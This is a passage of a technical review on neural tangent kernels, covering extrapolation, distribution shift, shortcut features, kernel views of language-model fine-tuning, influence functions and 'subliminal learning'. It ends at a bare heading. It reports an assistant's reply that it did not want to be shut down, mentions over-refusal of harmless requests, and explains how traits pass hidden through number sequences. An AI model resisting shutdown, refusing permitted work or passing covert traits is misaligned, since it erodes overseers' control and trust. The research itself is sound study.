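Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network in the infinite-width limit becomes linear far from its training data. As t grows, the input tv moves away from the origin in the direction v. If the network was trained with the squared loss, the slope of its output along this ray approaches a constant that depends on v and the training data, and the difference between the slope and the constant shrinks as 1/t.

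This happens because the ReLU units stop switching on or off. A unit with weights w and bias b outputs max(0, t(w·v) + b), which has one kink, at t = −b/(w·v). Beyond its kink, each unit is either zero or a straight line, so the sum of the units is a straight line once all the kinks are passed. If w·v and b have standard normal distributions, the share of units with a kink beyond distance t is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. Training barely moves the weights in this limit, so the kinks stay where they were at random initialization.

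A finite ReLU network becomes linear far enough from the training data in any direction, because it has a finite number of kinks. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary networks of various depths and widths are nearly linear even just outside the training range. They fitted straight lines to the trained networks' outputs there, and the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

This is a serious limitation for curved targets. Suppose a network learns x² on inputs from −1 to 1, matches its value and slope at 1, and continues in a straight line from there. It outputs 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. The outputs are in the right order, but the error grows. With a cosine, a straight line soon gets the order wrong too. In the experiments, networks extrapolated quadratic functions, square roots and cosines badly. They did well on linear functions and, with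 suitable training settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

Networks with other nonlinearities also extrapolated only some functions. Those with tanh units extrapolated a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Two-layer networks with units that square their input extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because each extra layer produces higher powers.

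Even a linear target requires training data in enough directions. Take a two-layer ReLU network with a single input number and no biases. Under the kernel formula given earlier, opposite inputs have zero similarity, so training only on x = 1 with label 1 doesn't correct the output at negative inputs. The trained network outputs 3 at x = 3 but 0 at x = −1. Adding the example x = −1 with label −1 makes it compute y = x everywhere. Xu and colleagues proved the general version: in d dimensions, 2d examples are enough to learn a linear target if they consist of d perpendicular directions and their opposites. With random training data, the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows, if the data cover every direction.

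Errors outside the training data were much larger when the experimenters held one input coordinate constant during training or kept some coordinates negative. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious cues. If every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, the collection lacks some combinations of features, and the condition for correct extrapolation fails.

### Building the nonlinearity into the network

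These results suggest a remedy, which is to put the nonlinear part of a task into the architecture and leave only linear steps to learn. Xu and colleagues tested it with graph neural networks, which repeatedly update each node of a graph by combining messages from its neighbours. A small ReLU network inside the model computes each message. One task was to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes, for which a classical algorithm repeats the update

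dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)]

Here dₖ(u) is the shortest distance to node u in at most k steps, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. If the architecture takes the minimum over the messages, the small network only has to add two numbers, and it can extrapolate addition. The more common design adds up the messages, so the small network has to approximate the minimum itself, which it can do within the training range but not far outside it.

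The models that took a minimum were much more accurate on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge lengths. The choice mattered less on graphs like those in training, so the difference is hard to see in ordinary test accuracy.

Changing the input can have the same effect. In a task about objects moving under gravity, the experimenters gave the network the quantity m(x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖³ for each pair of objects, where m is the mass of the attracting object and x′ − x is the displacement towards it. The network already had the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it made the remaining steps nearly linear. Predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. The method works only if someone already knows which nonlinearity the task requires.

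Courtois and colleagues found that a suitable architecture helps only if training finds the right weights. They studied the task of filling in a closed outline. Moving along a row of pixels, one is inside the shape after an odd number of crossings and outside after an even number. In the one-dimensional version, the input is a row of 128 zeros and ones, and the output at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. Two ReLU units can do the basic step, since for u and v equal to 0 or 1

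(u + v) mod 2 = max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

The researchers designed a convolutional network that could apply this step repeatedly, and trained it on 10,000 rows with ten ones each. With a width of 8 or more, it learned the rule, and its error on rows with 20 ones was 10⁻⁷. A width of 2 is enough in principle, but at widths below 8, training never found the solution unless it started very close to that solution. Enlarging one filter also prevented training from finding the solution at any width. A network with many more parameters learned an approximation, with an error of about 10⁻³ on rows with ten ones and 10⁻² on rows with 20.

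For the two-dimensional task, a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, was trained on 10,000 outlines. Its score was the area shared by the predicted and true shapes, divided by the total area the two cover together. The network scored 99.8% and also filled some tricky shapes it had not seen before, but it scored 51% on a still more complicated shape.

Courtois and his co-authors take these failures as support for Domingos's view that networks interpolate between known examples. But the path-kernel formula holds for any function that training produces, so it can't explain why the network that learned the exact rule extrapolated and the others didn't. The gradient kernel also required too much computation for the U-Net, so the U-Net's score of 51% could come from a lack of similar training shapes or from similarity to the wrong ones.

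### Predicting the error under a changed distribution

With a constant kernel, the effect of unfamiliar test inputs can be calculated. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the expected error when training and test inputs follow different distributions. Averaged over random training sets of P examples, the prediction of kernel regression is

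f(x) = Σᵨ [Pηᵨ / (Pηᵨ + κ)] aᵨφᵨ(x)

The functions φᵨ are the eigenfunctions of the kernel under the training distribution, ηᵨ are their eigenvalues, and aᵨ is the amount of φᵨ in the target. The constant κ depends on P, the eigenvalues and the strength of any penalty. The average prediction contains 90% of the target's amount of an eigenfunction when Pηᵨ = 9κ, and half when Pηᵨ = κ.

The test distribution doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only how much the missing parts of the target matter. The researchers express this effect through an overlap matrix, whose entries are the averages of φᵨ(x)φ_σ(x) over the test inputs. If the training and test distributions are the same, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

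For example, after training on two examples, the two-cue model had a remaining error of 0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂. The average square of this error is 0.08 minus 0.08 times the average of x₁x₂ over the test inputs. It is 0.08 if the test inputs still contain all four combinations of the cues equally often, 0 if the cues always agree and 0.16 if they always conflict. A change in the distribution of inputs can therefore reduce the error as well as increase it.

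Canatar and his co-authors checked the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines, using the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network of depth 3. They adjusted how often each image appeared in the test, first to minimize the predicted error and then to maximize it. Over 35 trials, the errors of both kernel regression and trained networks with 2,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions. However, the test images always came from the same 1,000, so the experiment changed how common each kind of image was without introducing new kinds.

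They also kept the test distribution fixed and looked for the best training distribution. With 30 training examples, the distribution they found gave more weight to typical digits, those close to the centre of their class, and training on it reduced the error. A distribution chosen for one number of examples could do worse than other distributions when the training set was larger.

For linear regression, the theory predicts that if the test inputs have the same variance in every direction, the expected squared error grows in proportion to that variance, because any error in the slope has a larger effect further from the origin. More training data can reduce this error, but if the training inputs never vary along a direction on which the target depends, the error from that direction remains however many examples there are.

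Leaving some directions out of the training inputs can still help when data are scarce. In one simulation, the target depended on 60 directions but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied only along those 40 gave a lower error than inputs that varied along all 60. Canatar and colleagues derived the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The formula applies to networks only while their kernel stays constant.

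### Neighbours under a trained kernel

When the kernel changes during training, one can examine which training cases are most similar to a given input under that kernel. Courtois and colleagues trained a network with layers of ten units to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points in a disk of radius 0.5. It classified all 1,024 training points correctly and put the boundary at a radius of about 0.75. They divided each kernel value by the lengths of the two gradients, leaving only the effect of the angle between them, and listed the 100 training points most similar to a chosen input. These nearly matched its 100 nearest neighbours in the plane. For this task, the network's answers are close to what one would expect from ordinary distance.

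*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* reports a different outcome for a harder version, in which the disk has a radius of 0.8. The 100 points nearest a chosen point in the plane often include both classes, while the 100 nearest under the trained kernel mostly share the chosen point's label, a pattern that developed during training. The result probably differs from the earlier one because the gap between the classes is narrower and ordinary distance no longer distinguishes them well enough, although the networks and training also differed.

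The experimenters also tracked the similarity between the centre of the disk and several other points. For (0.5, 0), inside the disk, it rose to nearly 1 with all four optimizers tested. For (1, 0), on the circle, it fell to about zero or below. It followed the same pattern for (1.2, 0), which lies outside the circle and beyond the training data. On this task, the kernel sensibly extended the distinction between disk and circle a short way past the data.

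Both groups also trained a linear classifier on the networks' gradients and found that it reproduced the boundaries well. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Courtois and his co-authors show that if the last layer is linear, the gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the activity of the previous layer. The network's output is then a linear function of the gradient, so a linear classifier can always separate the gradients of a network that classifies its training data perfectly.

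Another of their tasks shows how hard it can be to infer a network's prediction from its kernel. Each input was a row of 64 positions with two peaks, and the label was 1 if position 32 lay between them. After training on 1,024 rows, the network labeled all 2,016 possible rows correctly. Under its kernel, the rows most similar to a given row were those that shared exactly one peak with it. But the row with peaks at 10 and 20 shares a peak with the row at 10 and 25, which has the same label, and also with the row at 10 and 40, which has a different label. Both rows are also equally close to it in ordinary distance.

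A two-dimensional map of the gradients, drawn without using the labels, separated the rows into those with both peaks on the left, both on the right, or one on each side. The kernel thus contained the relevant distinction, but a list of the nearest cases didn't reveal it. The training set included half of all possible rows, so this test involved little extrapolation. With more than two peaks, networks trained with plain gradient descent were less accurate outside the training set, and switching to Adam fixed the problem.

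### Unfamiliar digits, printed digits and letters

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* also tests kernels on images further from the training data. In one experiment, a network learned to classify the handwritten digits 0 to 4. The experimenters then drew a two-dimensional map of its gradients for all ten digits. The digits 0 to 4, which were mixed together before training, now formed well-separated clusters, but 5 to 9 formed no distinct clusters, not even 7, which looks rather like a 1.

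The paper treats this as a failure of extrapolation. The network failed to form new categories, which is different from misclassifying new members of old ones. Nothing in its training required it to tell a 6 from a 9, and none of its five outputs is correct for either. The map shows that the learned kernel is a poor starting point for sorting the new digits, but it doesn't show which old digit each new one resembles.

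Printed digits are a better test of how a network extends the categories it learned, because they have correct labels. In a test with only ten printed images of each digit, a network trained on all ten handwritten digits recognised 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 relatively well, and 6, 7 and 9 poorly. Accuracy was higher for digits whose printed and handwritten forms were more similar under the kernel, as the kernel account predicts. The poor results could have come from low similarity to every handwritten digit or from high similarity to the wrong one.

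The letters M, N, U, V and A show a lack of similarity more clearly. After a network had trained on digits for 300 epochs, its kernel gave the letters uniformly low similarity to all the handwritten digits. This is arguably the right result, since no digit is a correct label for a letter, but an ordinary classifier must still output a digit. Its output then depends on small differences between the weak similarities and on what remains of the function the network computed before training.

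### Gradient directions that training never reached

The same paper proposes a way to detect such inputs. The method counts how many of the output's gradients at the training inputs are linearly independent, which is their rank. It then adds the gradients at the test inputs and counts again. If the rank goes up, the outputs at the test inputs depend on combinations of parameters that the training examples don't constrain. The paper calls this a rank gap.

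The experiment used a network with six hidden units,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, x − bᵢ)

and the target 2x + 1. The 100 training inputs ran from 0 to 1.98. When all six thresholds bᵢ started at 1, there was no rank gap, and the test error fell steadily. In a second run, one threshold started at 2.0, just beyond the largest training input. That unit was zero on every training example, so its parameters never received a correction. A rank gap appeared and persisted, and the test error stayed higher.

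Beyond x = 2, the untrained unit adds a₆(x − 2) to the output, where a₆ still has its random starting value. If a₆ is 0.5, the output at x = 4 is too high by 1, even if the other five units fit the line perfectly. Training still changes the output at x = 4 through the other units, so only part of the gradient there lacks any similarity to the training cases.

A rank gap is a warning sign rather than a measure of error. If a₆ started at zero, the gap would remain, but the unit would add nothing to the output and the extrapolation could be perfect. Large errors can also occur without a gap. Suppose the target is x² and all six thresholds lie well inside the training range. Past the last threshold, every entry of the gradient is a linear function of x, so the gradients at two training inputs there determine the gradients at all larger inputs. There is no rank gap, but the output continues in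 a straight line and is badly wrong at large x. The measure detects gradient directions that training never reached. It doesn't detect outputs that are in the right order but have the wrong values.

### Confounded cues and leading eigenfunctions

An input can also have plenty of similarity to the training data, but to the wrong part of it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study datasets in which most examples of a class share a cue that isn't part of the category, such as a watery background behind waterbirds. They model the data as a set of clusters. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the examples and has its centre at μₖ, and s is the average variance of the examples around their centres. With the kernel x · x′ and perpendicular centres, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

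λₖ = s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

so a network learns the directions of the larger clusters first. The preference also persists after training. From their formula for the best linear fit to the labels ±1, the size of the output at the centre of cluster k is πₖ‖μₖ‖²/(s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

For example, suppose each of two classes has a common cluster with 45% of all examples and a rare cluster with 5%, all the cluster centres have length 1, and s = 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0.55 for the common clusters and 0.15 for the rare ones, and the outputs at their centres are 0.82 and 0.33 in size. The outputs at the centres all have the right sign, but the scatter around the centres gives about 20% of the rare examples outputs with the wrong sign, compared with 2% of the common ones. If s is only 0.001, the outputs at the centres are 0.998 and 0.98 in size, and the imbalance hardly matters.

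In the two-cue model, a single counterexample removed the preference for the stronger cue. When the data are scattered, the preference can survive even if the training set includes counterexamples. Lim and colleagues point out that earlier work by Hermann and colleagues assumed very little scatter. Lim's group also trained a small ReLU network on four clusters in the plane, and its boundary depended on the sizes of the clusters only when the scatter was large.

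Lim and colleagues show that the cross-entropy loss can't fully explain shortcuts. Some researchers attribute shortcuts to this loss because it keeps pushing a classifier towards the largest possible margin. But with a strong enough penalty on large outputs, a linear network's boundary approaches the one it would have with the squared loss, and that boundary also favours the larger clusters.

Their main experiment with photographs used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. In the new training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land.

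| Test image | Share the network called a waterbird |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 92.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 47.2% |
| Landbird on water | 24.0% |
| Landbird on land | 0.6% |

The network used both the bird and the background, but a land background made it misclassify more than half of the waterbirds. This seems to have happened because a waterbird on land resembles the many training images of landbirds on land.

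The evidence that the kernel is responsible is less direct. The researchers wrote down shortcut rules that roughly matched the network's answers. For birds, the rule was to call a bird a waterbird only if it was both a waterbird and on water. On average, the kernel aligned more closely with the shortcut rules than with the true labels. For digits coloured to match their class 95% of the time, the difference was 0.098, varying by 0.013 between runs. For photographs of faces, where the task was to detect blond hair and most blond people were women, it was only 0.020, varying by 0.016. The researchers also chose the rules for the photographs after looking at the network's predictions, so some agreement between the rules and the predictions was guaranteed.

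Alignment can also mispredict which cue a network will rely on. In another test, the experimenters made the birds 40% smaller and trained ResNet-18 from random weights. Most of the birds were landbirds, and the network first learned to call every bird a landbird. The kernel was more aligned with the true labels than with the background throughout, but the network's final predictions on test images matched the background more closely than the true labels.

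A network's starting weights can determine which of two confounded cues it relies on. Lim and colleagues made a set of photographs in which 95% of the cats but 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied more on colour. One pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the animal, and throughout training its kernel was more closely aligned with the true labels than with colour.

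## Evidence from language models

Pretraining turns random weights into a language model that predicts text well, and fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower task, often with few examples. Pretraining changes the model's features too much for a constant kernel to describe the process, but fine-tuning may change them little enough that a constant kernel can.

### Why fine-tuning can be lazy

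By Chizat and colleagues' criterion, training is lazy when the starting error is small compared with how strongly the output responds to the weights. Pretraining helps make later training on related tasks lazy because it reduces the starting error. In the four-parameter network, learning (1, 0) with label 1 from weights of 0.1 raised the first cue's kernel value from 0.02 to 2. If the label then changes to 1.1, u₁ and v₁ only have to grow from 1 to about 1.05, which raises the kernel value from 2 to 2.2.

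In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for language models as their width goes to infinity. They assume that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the new task perfectly, given a suitable prompt. Fine-tuning then needs only tiny corrections, so the output changes linearly with the weights and the gradients keep their pretrained values. The proof depends mainly on this assumption, and only experiments can show whether real tasks come close to meeting it.

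The prompt matters because it defines the output that fine-tuning adjusts. Malladi and her co-authors classify a film review by adding "It was ___." to it and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. They decide whether a sentence is subjective by adding "This is ___." and comparing the scores for "subjective" and "objective". The kernel consists of dot products of gradients of these scores, so the same pretrained weights give a different similarity for each question.

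### The test on 14 tasks

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. For each of 14 classification tasks, the researchers drew five small training sets, with either 16 or 64 examples per class, and made three checks:

- A kernel machine using the pretrained model's tangent kernel had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
- The linearized model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
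- The kernel's entries had to change by less than 2 on average, relative to their starting values.

By their count, the kernel machine consistently passed the first check on 12 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently passed all three. With 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent, some of the accuracies were:

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Kernel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
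| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Topic of a news article | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The researchers also tested a common alternative to a prompt, a new classifier on top of the pretrained model. The kernel machine then scored up to 16 points lower than fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points.

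Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to poor prompts. Their prompt for question types was little more than a colon, and their prompt for implication ungrammatically put the word "Maybe" between two sentences. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit all of them. The pretrained model did much better than chance on two implication tasks where the kernel machine failed, and it was near chance on two similar tasks where the kernel machine succeeded. If laziness depended only on how well the model could do the task beforehand, we would expect the reverse.

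The thresholds are also lenient. A kernel entry that triples has a relative change of 2, and a linearized model that recovers half the improvement may still disagree with the fine-tuned model in many cases. The experiments therefore show that the pretrained kernel is often good enough for a task with few examples, and that fine-tuning often roughly resembles kernel regression.

Most people fine-tune language models with Adam. Early in training, Adam's steps depend only on the sign of each weight's gradient, so the similarity becomes ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)). Malladi and colleagues proved that this formula holds when training is otherwise lazy. Because the formula isn't symmetric in x and x′, they also tested a version that takes the sign of both gradients, and the two did about equally well on most tasks. The formula applies only to early training, and they cite work showing that no kernel describes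 Adam in general when batches are large.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A has r rows, and r is called the rank. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

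In the version that Malladi and colleagues analyse, B starts at random values and A at zero. At first only A changes, and its gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the rank is high enough, but the approximation is crude at low ranks. When the parts of two gradients that B projects are at right angles, their projections in a single layer typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√r at rank r, which is 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.06 at rank 256. Adding up many layers averages out some of this noise.

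Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured how far LoRA fine-tuning departs from its linearized version, again with RoBERTa-base. They added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights and proved that a suitable penalty limits the gap between the two models. On the film reviews of SST-2, they found:

| Penalty | Distance the weights moved | Gap between the outputs of the two models | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
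|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The researchers conclude that the penalty makes the models more similar with little loss in performance. This holds for strong penalties, but a penalty of 1 widened the gap even though the weights moved only a fifth as far as without one. Even the smaller gaps are considerable. Without a penalty, the two models' predictions diverged by 0.54 on average, as they would if the fine-tuned model gave a label a probability of 99% and the linearized model gave it 55%. On CoLA, a grammar task, the penalty worked more as intended. A strength of 10 reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 and left the accuracy almost unchanged.

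The pretrained kernel was a better predictor of which tasks would be hard. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it on only 32 training examples and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both. For one choice of layers, as the ratio fell across four tasks from 2,320 to 451, 39 and 9.6, accuracy after fine-tuning rose each time, from 73% to 89%. Within a single task, the ratio was little help in choosing which layers to train. On restaurant and shop reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on the layers, while accuracy stayed at 88.2%.

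Other recent work mostly assumes this kind of laziness. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) bases a training method on the linear approximation and cites earlier experiments to support that approximation. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) builds on a proof that the kernel of a very wide, fully connected network stays constant even when training starts from pretrained weights.

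### How training on one answer changes the others

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so training on one answer changes the probabilities of the rest. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the one-step learning equation to these probabilities. For a model that picks one word from a vocabulary, a training step of size η on the input x′ changes the log-probabilities at x by

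Δ log π(x) = −η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′)

up to terms of order η². G is the error term, the model's current probabilities minus the target. K is the tangent kernel, now a table with an entry for every pair of words, since each word has its own score and its own gradient. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, which takes into account that the probabilities must add up to 1. For longer answers, one adds up the contributions of all the words in the training answer.

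Suppose a question has three possible one-word answers: the training answer, a synonym and an unrelated word. The model gives them probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. Each word's kernel value with itself is 1, the synonym's value with the training answer is 0.5, and the other entries are zero. The first step changes the three log-probabilities by 1.37, 0.87 and −0.28 times the learning rate η, so the synonym becomes more likely although the model never trains on it. If the kernel stays constant, the synonym peaks at about 19%, then falls to about 11% by the time the training answer reaches 80%. It falls because similarity raises it less as the error shrinks, and the probabilities must sum to one, so the training answer's gains begin to reduce it.

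Ren and Sutherland found this rise and fall in real models. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred answers from a dataset of conversations, and tracked the probability of other answers to 500 of the questions. Paraphrases of the preferred answer and answers that human raters had rejected became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Random word sequences and scrambled versions of the preferred answer became less likely from the start, as expected if their similarity to ordinary English is low.

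By contrast, the probability of a preferred answer from the training set kept rising even when it was paired with the wrong question, because the model was also training on that answer with the right question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one source of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

They also measured the similarity between kinds of answers by training on one kind and observing the effect on the others. By this measure, answers written by ChatGPT were very similar to each other regardless of meaning, perhaps because they often use the same phrases. A person sorting the answers by whether they address the question would group them quite differently.

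The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training, which is weaker than assuming a constant kernel. Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption for handwritten digits and for language models. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) applies the same equation to models that also process images. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study models that refuse harmless requests, but follows only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer.

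The error term explains why direct preference optimization (DPO), when run for long, often makes even the preferred answers less likely. DPO trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and their scores do not affect each other through the kernel. Training the model to make the last one less likely changes the log-probabilities by 0.17, −0.33, −0.44 and −1.52 times η. Probability moves from the other three answers to the most likely one.

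Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their experiments, the log-probability of the sequence made up of the model's top choice for each word rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO, while the other answers they tracked became less likely. They reduced the effect by also training on the rejected answers before DPO, so that DPO no longer pushed down answers that were already improbable. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The squeezing effect occurs even in simple logistic regression, so the success of this fix supports the equation's error term more than the claim that gradient similarity governs what spreads.

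### Tracing an output back to training documents

If gradient similarity governs how learning spreads between examples, it should help identify the training examples behind a particular output. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a trained classifier's tangent kernel, scale it so that every input has similarity 1 to itself, and fit a new kernel machine to the same training labels. Each training example's contribution to an output is its weight times its similarity to the new input, plus an equal share of the machine's constant term.

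To check the substitute, they compared its confidence in the correct label with the network's. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in every experiment, including one with BERT-base, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. On their measure, 0.7 means that the two models order about 85% of input pairs the same way. However, the contributions describe the substitute, not the course of training.

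Influence functions address a different question: how would the output change if a training document counted slightly more or less? Apart from a sign, the estimate for document z and output f(x) is

I(x, z) = ∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

where L(z) is the loss on the document and H is the Hessian of the training loss. Without H⁻¹, this would be the tangent kernel times the loss derivative. The inverse Hessian reduces the weight of directions in which the loss curves sharply, which are usually those that many documents share. Lin, who found grammatical features in the leading eigenvectors of Gemma's tangent kernel, points out that the inverse Hessian suppresses just those leading directions. The two methods can therefore disagree about which documents matter.

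For example, suppose a model's output is linear in its two weights. Ninety-nine training documents have the gradient (1, 0), one has the gradient (0, 1), and all have the same loss derivative. For a new input with gradient (1, 1), the tangent kernel gives every document the same score. With the squared loss, the Hessian is 99 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so the single document has 99 times as much influence as each of the others. The inverse matrix in kernel regression corrects for near-duplicates in a similar way.

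A language model's Hessian is far too large to invert, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential documents for their smallest models often shared words with the output but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it, while those for the largest models more often shared its theme. For an assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down, the influential documents for the large model included science fiction about a machine that wants to survive. In larger models, documents in one language also had more influence on outputs in another.

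However, a document's influence fell almost to zero if it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the output. Training on either "the first president was Washington" or "Washington was the first president" seemed to do little to help the model produce the other, though a person would regard them as the same fact.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to reasoning. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems they usually didn't, but many showed how to solve problems of that kind, and a document that influenced the model on one problem tended to influence it on others that needed the same procedure. The similarity here is in the solution procedure, which a comparison of words or topics would not capture.

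The direct test of these estimates would be to remove the documents and retrain, but this is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, and Grosse and colleagues did not do it. They instead checked their approximation on smaller networks against a gentler change, in which a trained model continues training with extra weight on one document and a penalty for moving far from its current state. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) had shown that this comparison is fairer, because influence estimates for neural networks match the effect of the gentler change well but often match the effect of retraining without an example poorly. A high score is therefore good evidence that the trained model is sensitive to a document, but weaker evidence that the model would have behaved differently without it.

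### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a case in which a person would see no likeness between the training data and the behaviour it produced. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. One model, the teacher, had a trait such as a fondness for cats and wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student then named cats more often when asked about its favourite animal. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

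Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs. The student's step cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever inputs are used. Unless the two steps are at right angles, the student's step also lowers the loss the teacher trained on.

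For a model with one output and the squared loss, the proof is short. Let z be the example that gave the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights moved by ε∇f(z). On a number sequence x, its output then differs from the student's by εK(x, z). Training the student to remove this difference moves its weights by ηεK(x, z)∇f(x), which changes its output on z by

ηε K(x, z)²

Each number sequence's effect on the student's output on z is proportional to the square of their gradient similarity, so the sequence either leaves that output unchanged or moves it towards the teacher's. If the gradients have length 1 and the similarity is 0.01 or −0.01, one sequence has a ten-thousandth of the effect of imitating the teacher on z itself. Ten thousand such sequences therefore have about the same effect as imitating the teacher once on z. The sequences can look unrelated to cats because the link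 depends on tiny gradient similarities that only the models' shared weights define.

The same calculation shows why the starting weights matter. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different kernel, and the square becomes a product of the teacher's similarity and the student's. These can have opposite signs, so the contributions of many sequences tend to cancel. The theorem guarantees progress only on the teacher's training loss. On a different question z* about the same trait, the change is ηεK(z*, x)K(x, z), which can be negative, so the trait may not show up there.

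*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The experiments used 10,000 number sequences per dataset and mainly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and a small Gemma model. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at all.

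This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of a single small step but not its size. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because these teachers got their trait from an instruction in the prompt rather than from a gradient step. LoRA isn't necessary in every setting either. Cloud and colleagues saw a similar transfer without LoRA in small digit classifiers, where a student learned to recognise digits from a teacher's outputs on random noise. They also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

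The effect also depended heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen at rank 8 with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. The model then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that instruction, but in 0.9% under its usual one. When they used the usual instruction in both training and testing, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and turning it off only at that word removed most of it.

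The tangent kernel suggests a partial explanation. For a single weight matrix, the gradient similarity of two texts is a sum over pairs of positions, one from each text. Each pair contributes the similarity of the activations entering the matrix times the similarity of the gradients at its output. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so if two texts open with the same instruction, their activations there are identical. A request for numbers and a question about animals can therefore have similar gradients through their shared opening. But a shared opening is not enough, because the student showed almost no preference for wolves when the instruction was a few sentences of gibberish, the same in training and testing.

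## Arguments about whether a learned kernel settles what counts as similar

In subliminal learning, gradient similarity linked lists of numbers to a fondness for cats, although a person would see no likeness between them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that questions about what is similar have no answer until someone says which respects count and how much each one matters. By his argument, we can't say whether the person or the network is right about similarity without first specifying these.

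### Goodman's argument

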